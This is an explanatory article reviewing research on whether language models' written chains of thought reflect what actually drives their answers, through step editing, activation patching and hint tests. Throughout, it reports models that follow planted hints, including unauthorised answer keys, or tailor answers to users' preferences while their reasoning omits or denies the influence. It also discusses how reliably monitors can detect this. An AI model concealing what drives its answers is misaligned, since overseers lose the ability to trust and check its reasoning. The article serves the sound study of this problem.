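This inequality can hold even if the added text makes sense to no one. Kambhampati compares producing such text to mumbling words to jog one's memory. In one of the group's studies, showing people a chain of thought or a summary of it made them trust the answer more, whether or not it was correct. The group therefore recommends checking the solution itself.

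The developers of DeepSeek R1 drew attention to places where the model writes "aha", as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues go too far when they reply that a model has no internal state for "aha" to report, and that writing it only adds one more token to the model's input. Something in the network made "aha" the likely next token. Whether that happens mostly when the network has just computed a useful result is an empirical question, but if it does, "aha" is evidence of the result even if writing it changes nothing.

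Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, takes the opposite view. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine, discussing an OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. He invited people to look at the chain of thought that OpenAI had released. He also dismissed some of the critical research, attributing a well-known set of negative results from Apple to a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do.

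The proof is strong evidence of what the model can do, and Kambhampati, who told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times", doesn't dispute that. But the proof does not show what role the chain of thought played, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. Bubeck's reply to the Apple results doesn't answer the maze experiments either. Apple's researchers found that models failed at hard problems, and that finding could be overturned if better models solved them. In the maze experiments, models succeeded without valid traces, so greater accuracy alone would not refute the results.

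Bubeck could make a better argument from the limits of a single pass. If a proof needs more successive steps than the network has layers, the model must store some intermediate results in the text it writes. That would be a reason to think its chain of thought helped produce the proof by carrying those results. Kambhampati could accept this and still deny that a reader can tell from the text what the results are.

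The maze experiments cannot settle the question for the models Bubeck has in mind, which are far larger and were trained very differently. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the latest ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

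## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing the step and letting the model continue from there. If the answer changes as the new step implies, the content of the step mattered. If the answer stays the same, the step may have had no effect, but there are other explanations. Researchers can change either the text or the network's internal states at that point in the text, and the two methods don't always give the same result.

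### Changing a sentence

Most of these experiments follow *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those TV owners have at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and chose that answer.

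The researchers then used another model to insert a mistake, so that the second step gave 20% instead of 24%. The original model continued from there, wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%, and chose 4.67%.

The altered step clearly influenced the answer, since the model used 20% even though the question still said 24%. But the step implied an answer of 6%, which was not among the options. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, although 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. They counted any change of answer, but an answer can also change merely because an edit confuses the model.

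In another test, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. The last two columns below show roughly what proportion of answers changed, averaged over all the places where they cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
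| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought influenced the model's answers most on algebra, where the model did badly without it, and least on easy science questions, where the model hardly needed it. On the logic questions, the chain of thought often changed the answer but didn't make the model noticeably more accurate.

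On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning, where "faithful" means accurately representing the process behind the answer. That goes beyond what they measured, because written reasoning can accurately report a hidden calculation without influencing the answer. They acknowledge that reasoning written after a conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that they could not independently observe the model's real process.

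### When the model corrects the change

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes the test in the notation of causal models. Let *q* be the question and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the steps. The answer is a function of both:

a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ)

In the intervention do(sₖ = s′ₖ), the experimenter replaces step *k* with a contradictory one. The model then rewrites all the later steps and gives a new answer, *a\**. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the similarity between the original answer and *a\**, so it is 0 if they are the same.

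The "do" marks an intervention, so an inserted error, unlike one the model makes by itself, can't be a sign of an internal error that also affected the answer.

Khanzadeh reversed the first step of reasoning by an agent built on GPT-4o. In one case, the agent had to start from a premise denying that humans cause global warming, but its final answer barely changed. The answer stayed nearly the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of scientific cases and 20% of mathematical ones. Khanzadeh concludes that in such cases the written reasoning is for show and the model's prior knowledge determines the answer.

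But Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual view. A student who copies a false first line may notice the mistake, correct it and then rely on the correction. Her answer would be the same as if she had never seen the false line, but her written work could still have affected it. Likewise, the agent's unchanged answers don't show that the sentences it wrote after the inserted premise had no effect.

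The three percentages also warrant caution. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but reports auditing 30 chains of thought, and it would take at least 40 to produce all three percentages.

### Steps that back each other up

An edit can also fail to change an answer because the answer is overdetermined. Suppose a model has to say whether 190,747 is prime, and writes two steps:

1. 190,747 = 53 × 3,599.
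2. 190,747 = 59 × 3,233.

Either step alone shows that the number isn't prime. Suppose also that the model can't factorise the number without writing, and that it guesses "prime" if it has neither step.

| Steps left in the text | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both | Not prime |
| Only the first | Not prime |
| Only the second | Not prime |
| Neither | Prime |

As with Ruth's verdict, removing one at a time would suggest that neither had an effect. Only removing both shows that the model's conclusion depended on at least one of them.

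*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges this problem for its own test, which removes steps one at a time. It grants that a model with several routes to an answer would look as though its steps were decorative even if it used them all. The paper still calls a change of answer a necessary condition of faithfulness, but the condition isn't necessary if a model can use all its steps and fail the test.

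Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, use a score that partly avoids the problem. This is the study behind the finding that 30% to 60% of steps had little causal effect. The researchers slightly alter the numbers in a step, ask for the answer immediately afterwards, and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

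score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

We can apply the same idea to the factorisations by deleting steps instead of altering their numbers. The second step makes no difference while the first is present, but makes a difference of 1 once the first has been deleted. Its score is the average, ½ (0 + 1) = 0.5, whereas deleting it alone would have given 0.

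In a later version of the study with newer models, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering such a step changed the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. About 30% of the steps from a larger model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, scored that low.

Zhao and colleagues checked the score by removing many steps together. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. This is better evidence than single deletions, because if the low-scoring steps could only substitute for each other, removing them together would have lowered accuracy. It still doesn't show that every low-scoring step was unused, since the remaining high-scoring steps could have made up for the loss.

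The researchers could also make a model use a step that it had been ignoring. They took the difference between internal states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the states at an ignored step. In some cases, the model then followed a correct check that it had written but not used, and corrected an earlier error.

If one edit leaves an answer unchanged, there are at least five possible explanations, and some of them can be tested.

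| Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|
| The step had no effect | Test the other four explanations |
| The altered step implies the same answer | Make a change that implies a different answer |
| Another written step is enough | Alter both steps |
| The model corrected the change | Ask for the answer straight after the altered step |
| The network had the result internally | See whether the model can answer without writing |

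The second explanation is easy to overlook. For example, changing 3,599 to 3,601 makes the first factorisation false, but it still implies that the number isn't prime. The last test is only suggestive, because a model that *can* work out an answer internally may still have taken it from the text.

Still, if the answer stays the same when we repeat the test, we can conclude that the original content of that step wasn't necessary for it, given everything else the model had.

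### Whether later steps matter less

If the model has reached its answer before it stops writing, its last steps may matter less than earlier ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. (This Ye is not the philosopher with the theory of basing.) They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and measured how far the model's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one:

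loss = 100 × (original margin − new margin) / |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, for example, the loss is 75%. On school arithmetic, the average loss was about 97% for Llama 3.1 8B. On logic puzzles, it was −52% for Gemma 2 9B, so Gemma favored the correct answer *more* strongly when its reasoning was corrupted. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, so its accuracy did not reveal this effect.

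The researchers call the step where corruption does the most damage the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and say that later steps contribute little or even do harm. In their table of results, however, the horizon ranges from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. For two of the three models, it came at the end of the chain on logic puzzles, so no later decay could be observed.

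A small effect late in the chain would also be hard to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues admit, the earlier steps may already contain everything needed for the answer. If a calculation has already reached $18, corrupting a last line that repeats the figure may not change the answer, even if the model used the calculation. Zhao and colleagues kept the earlier steps, asked for the answer right after the altered step, and found that later steps tended to have more effect. The two studies differ in models, tasks and methods, so there is not yet good evidence for a general rule about where the influential steps occur in a chain of thought.

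### Changing the network's internal states

Editing the text can show how a model responds to a different step, but the model may process an inconsistent text differently from the one it wrote. *Activation patching* changes the model's internal states (or *activations*) without changing the text. Researchers run the model on a slightly different problem, record its activations at the step of interest, and copy them into the original run.

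Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied both methods to the same problems. Their problems consist of invented facts about invented names. We can illustrate them with four facts:

- The mentor of Dask is Pellim.
- The rival of Pellim is Torv.
- The mentor of Orlo is Wexa.
- The rival of Wexa is Unn.

The model is asked for the rival of Dask's mentor. It should first write "Pellim", the mentor's name, and then answer "Torv", Pellim's rival. The researchers prepare a second version in which Dask's mentor is Wexa, run the model on it, and record the model's internal states where it writes "Wexa". They then copy those states into the first run at the point where the model writes "Pellim". The text still reads "Pellim", but if the model now answers "Unn", Wexa's rival, the copied states have affected the answer as predicted.

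This is stricter than counting any change, since confusion would be unlikely to produce exactly "Unn". The real problems required two to six look-ups and included irrelevant facts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. The researchers patched mainly at layer 8.

| What the researchers changed | Answer moved to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Internal states at the written step | 76.9% |
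| Internal states at a random position | 11.3% |
| Internal states at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The text of the step | 88.2% |

So the written steps mattered for most of these answers. Patching a step was nearly as effective as patching the fact it came from, and the researchers treat patching the fact as the upper limit of the method's effect. As a check, they patched the states after the model had answered, and no answers changed. When they copied in a name from an unrelated problem, the model gave that name in only 1% to 15% of cases.

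The effect disappeared by layer 20. The researchers suggest that the later text had already drawn on the step's content from earlier layers, so changing it at higher layers came too late.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the written steps matter. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14, a difference of 11.4 percentage points over all the matched cases. The difference was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points with two look-ups, and fell to 6.6 points with six. They recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds.

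But part of the difference may come from the limits of patching. The layers below the patch still contain the original name, which the model can use when it generates later words. Text editing scored 88.2%, while patching the underlying fact scored 83%. If 83% is the most patching can score, it would fall below text editing even if every written step had its full effect. So while the text-editing score may be too high, the patching score may also be too low.

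Patching can also suggest that a model relied on something it had not used. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites evidence that changing part of an internal state can alter the output through a parallel pathway that was previously dormant. This would be like making Omar rely on the eyewitness and then concluding that he had relied on her all along. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the whole state at each position, so this finding doesn't apply directly to their experiment, but it is a reason not to treat patching as conclusive.

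The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps than Qwen3-4B did. In the smaller model, patching produced the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases and text editing in 67.6%. Its patching score fell from 68.4% with two look-ups to 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Lanham and colleagues usually found the opposite, with larger models depending less on their steps. The difference may be because a large model could answer many of the questions in their study without writing anything.

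The experiment tested two small models from one family on artificial look-up problems, and the instructions required the models to write every intermediate name. Ordinary reasoning about mathematics or code may contain more repetition and more routes to the answer, so the 76.9% figure may not apply there.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tried a different internal test using a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a network's internal state into many features that may correspond to concepts. For each question, they looked for features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features made the direct answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other active features had little effect.

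The overlap between the two sets of features hardly predicted the effect of removing the shared ones. In cases with above-median overlap, the chance of an above-median effect was 54%, compared with 50% overall. So finding the same concepts in both cases doesn't show that they matter to the answer. Even a large effect shows only that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after a chain of thought. A hidden computation could produce the features in both cases without the written reasoning having any influence.

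### Requiring the text to be consistent

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, require more than influence. On their definition, a model reasons faithfully on a problem if it meets two conditions:

1. **Stance consistency.** The reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or the model explicitly identifies the reason for changing its mind. This must hold both normally and after the researchers intervene.
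2. **Causal influence.** The intervention changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

The researchers began each model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They tested 12 open models on a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. They counted only cases in which the flawed argument supported a different conclusion from the one the model had reached by itself.

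The models failed to meet the definition in 49.7% of cases. The average pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. Larger models weren't consistently better. Qwen3-32B passed far more often than Qwen3-8B, but gpt-oss-120b passed less often than gpt-oss-20b.

Most failures came from inconsistency after the intervention rather than a lack of influence, so they don't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer in half the cases. For example, a model might continue from an argument for 15, switch to 12 without explanation, and answer 12. The text is misleading, but the model may well have taken its answer from what it wrote after the switch.

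The second condition can also fail a model for rejecting a flawed argument. Suppose the model points out exactly where the inserted argument goes wrong and gives its original, correct answer. Its text is consistent, but it fails by the definition because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. It would have passed if it had accepted the flawed argument and given the wrong answer. Resisting a bad argument is normally a sign of responding to reasons, so the score is a poor measure of whether a model uses good reasons.

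The comparisons between versions of the same model are more informative. Han and colleagues found that training on examples of reasoning largely preserved the pass rate. Adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers and formatting, lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. This resembles the maze experiment in which rewarding correct paths made models solve more mazes but produce fewer valid traces. But some of the decline could be due to the models becoming better at rejecting the inserted argument.

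### Scoring only correct answers

In many experiments, researchers discard the problems a model gets wrong before they alter its reasoning. This seems sensible, since an alteration is hard to interpret if the model had already made a mistake. Pan and Pan (2026) point out in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* that discarding these problems also changes which problems the score describes.

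Let *C* be 1 when the model gets the original problem right and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 when its answer changes correctly after the intervention. The difference between the score for correct answers and the score for all answers is:

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive if the two successes tend to occur together. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 problems right. After the intervention, it gets 30 of those and 20 of the others right. Its new score is 50% on all the problems, but 60% on those it originally got right. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.50 gives the gap of 10 percentage points.

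In arithmetic experiments, GLM-5.3 scored 50.7% on all 1,000 problems and 58.1% on those it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points in the same direction, but of these only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant. The gaps arise partly because models get easier problems right more often and also respond better to changes in them. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

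The researchers produced these figures by changing a value in the problem and presenting the result as a separate task, not by editing the models' own reasoning. A correct response may therefore partly reflect skill at arithmetic, which makes a positive gap unsurprising. The size of the gap may be different in experiments that edit a chain of thought, but the formula applies to both kinds of experiment because it is just algebra. Pan and Pan recommend scoring all the problems whenever the correct response to the change can be specified.

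Ye and colleagues kept only problems that the model had answered correctly. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did the same, and also required the right format. This left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B but only 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller model's score of 54.8% therefore covers fewer than half the problems, and may be too high for the whole set if the model used its written steps less on the problems it got wrong.

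## Causes that the written reasoning leaves out

Editing a chain of thought can show whether its words affect the answer, but it can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. To find such influences, researchers change the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions what they changed.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, reproduce an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model chose A 26% of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it chose A 70% of the time. Most of the explanations cited the candidates' qualities and ages, but none cited gender.

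### Adding a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. A blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, treats this as evidence against a simple causal picture:

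*question → chain of thought → answer*

The evidence isn't conclusive, because a bias could still reach the answer through the text by affecting which arguments the model writes.

Later researchers usually ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and calculate:

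score = switches whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose we test a model on 100 invented prompts, with and without a hint. Each prompt has four options, and the hint always favours one the model did not choose without it. With the hint, 50 answers stay the same, 10 change to another unhinted option, and 40 change to the hinted option. If 14 of those 40 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the score is 14/40 = 35%.

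Some of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. We should not expect the chain of thought to acknowledge a hint that had no effect. Researchers at Anthropic therefore divide the score by α, which we can understand as the share of switches that are not due to chance:

corrected score = min(score / α, 1)

We can estimate α by assuming that an answer that changes by chance is equally likely to move to any other option. Ten answers moved to the two unhinted options, five to each, so about five of the 40 that moved to the hinted option probably did so by chance too. This gives α = 35/40 = 0.875 and a corrected score of 0.35/0.875 = 40%. The correction also assumes that none of those five chains of thought mentions the hint. We can estimate how many answers the hint changed without knowing which ones, as with the students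 who answered "Tide".

The AI evaluation organisation METR criticises the assumption of equal chances in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model that has ruled out two options will guess between the other two. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on a set of hard science questions without any clue, and the model got 52 wrong the first time but answered 16 of those correctly the second time.

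We can avoid the assumption by asking our 100 questions again without the hint. If 12 answers move to the option that the hint would have favoured, only about 28 of the 40 switches are due to the hint. Then α = 0.7 and the corrected score is 50%. We can also make lucky guesses unlikely. For example, *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly, and gives hints that point to wrong answers.

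### How often models mention the hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as the user's own guess, and others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned the hint in its chain of thought for 25% of the answers that appeared to rely on one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 39%.

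Both models are now out of date, and studies of newer ones have produced widely different results. Young tested 12 open models, some from early 2026, on 498 questions with the same six categories of hint. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues reported only 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma 4 12B. They used casual remarks as hints, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". Each of their percentages is based on about 100 switches or fewer. Both models are also small, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

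The method makes a large difference even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge counted more things as acknowledgement. The correction for chance can't explain the gap, because it only raises scores and Young did not apply it.

Young also scored the same chains of thought in two ways. In the first, Young counted a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain keywords, such as "professor said", and otherwise had three models vote. In the second, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

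| Hint | Acknowledged, by keywords and votes | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The problem is clearest with the professor's opinion. Nearly all the chains of thought passed the keyword method, but Claude judged that only about half presented his opinion as something the answer depended on.

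In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, with information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email search, and was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. They counted only chains of thought that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

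In all 15 models, chains of thought recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues also calculate how often an answer follows the preference without any such record:

unrecorded rate = rate of following the preference × (1 − share of those answers with a recorded decision)

If 50% of answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without recording the decision. The actual unrecorded rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from tools than when it came from the user's message.

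Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Each question has two sides, and answers followed the stated preference only 43% to 58% of the time in the four conditions. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the information. But if information from tools has less influence, a larger share of the matching answers could be coincidences, in which the model made no decision to follow the preference that its written reasoning could record.

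### Omission, denial and idle citation

A chain of thought can misrepresent the causes of an answer in different ways. Suppose a professor's opinion makes a model switch its answer to B on a chemistry question.

| Failure | What the chain of thought contains | Does counting mentions of the hint detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Arguments for B, with nothing about the professor | Yes |
| Denial | A statement that the professor's opinion made no difference | Not with a simple keyword search |
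| Idle citation | A melting point that had no effect on the answer | No |

The shoppers in the stocking study did not mention the position of the stockings when asked for their reasons, and denied that it had affected them when asked directly. A keyword search for "professor" can count a denial as an honest disclosure, because both contain the word. Luo and colleagues avoid this by telling their judge not to count a chain of thought that mentions the hint only to reject it.

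*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants a fragment in a model's reasoning to test whether the model admits its influence. One fragment is an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. If the model leaves him out, it omits the influence by later giving some other reason, or denies it by saying that nothing of the kind affected the answer.

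Whether a cause seems to be left out can also depend on which part of the output we check. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer may just be too short to repeat everything in the reasoning.

Detecting an idle citation requires changing the cited factor to see whether the answer changes. Luo and colleagues did this with questions designed to bring out social biases. For Qwen3.5-27B, they found 12 omissions (factors that influenced answers much more than the explanations suggested) and 25 idle citations (factors that the explanations cited much more than their influence warranted).

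To fix omissions, they change the answer rather than the explanation. They delete from the question every factor that the explanation does not credit, then ask it again. In the nursing example, the model would have to choose without knowing the candidates' genders. The method reduced the number of hidden factors for Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6, but it does not address explanations that cite a factor with no effect on the answer.

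### Mentioned but not used

A model told that a professor favors B may work out B for itself and then add that the professor agrees. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) note in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a mention can come in a final check, after the reasoning is complete. Researchers should therefore judge whether a hint influenced an answer by whether adding the hint changed the answer, rather than by whether the model mentioned it.

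To tell whether a mention of the hint is evidence that the hint was needed, we also need cases in which the hint favours the answer the model had already given. If chains of thought credit the hint in 35% of those cases too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the mention is not evidence that the hint was needed. The hint may still have been one of two sufficient causes, like the fingerprints that convinced Ruth. A model trained to credit every hint would score 100% on the usual test, but its acknowledgements would not be evidence of what had changed its answers.

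### Used but not mentioned

A hint that the written reasoning doesn't mention can still affect the answer through that reasoning. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write down points in favour of B and overlook those against it. The written points would still lead to the answer, but the hint would be one of their causes. Similarly, the position of the stockings might have made the weave feel finer. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes rerunning the model from different places in its reasoning to see whether such a bias enters at one step or builds up gradually.

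*Causal mediation analysis* separates the part of an effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that does not. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a model answers B 10% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with it. We delete the hint but keep the chain of thought the model wrote when it had the hint. If the model now answers B 50% of the time, the chain of thought alone accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points, even if it never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava report that hints can affect answers through chains of thought that do not mention them.

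They argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since no readable text could list everything that affects a large network's output. In their three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that accompanied a switched answer did not mention the hint. When they replaced these chains of thought with an ellipsis, answers under the professor hint changed in about 20% to 40% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, but generally in less than 20% for the other two models. So some of the chains of thought did affect the answer, though most could be replaced without changing it.

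Their other argument is weaker. They generated many responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's opinion, it was close to 90%, and they conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from giving the model too little room. But if each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability for 16 responses would be:

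1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone who reads a single response would find the hint only 13% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, generating more responses hardly helped.

### When the answer needs the written steps

A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so we have little reason to expect the opinion to appear in its chain of thought. METR tested clues that the model had to work out, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The researchers chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all of 10 attempts, then gave it a clue to the answer. They also measured the probability the model gave to the clue's solution when it had to answer immediately. If this was 1% or less, they classified the clue as needing written reasoning.

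METR distinguishes strict faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, from relaxed faithfulness, which is also met if the text shows every major step. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7 to get 23. This reasoning is faithful only in the relaxed sense, because it gives a false source for the numbers but shows the calculation that produced the answer.

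Among 21,272 responses with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed even the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, models were unreliable even with complex clues. The experiment was also artificial, since the models often ignored the clues until METR wrote a prompt to get them to use the clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

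An incomplete chain of thought can still show that something is wrong. METR gave another model the problem and the response, but not the clue, and asked whether the answer came from solving the problem. That model flagged 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. But if only 100 of 10,000 responses used a clue, the same rates would produce about 99 correct flags and 376 false ones, so about four flags in five would be wrong. The responses that didn't use a clue also came from easier problems, which may have made detection easier.

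An influence is harder to detect when the model can act on it without writing out any reasoning. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score how far answers had been tailored to a user's preferences. It scored a tailored answer above an untailored one only 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this rate by at most two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. This fits METR's expectation that simple influences, such as an applicant's gender in a hiring decision, may leave no trace in the written reasoning.

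METR also expects that models may eventually become capable enough to do without a chain of thought on tasks that now require one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.
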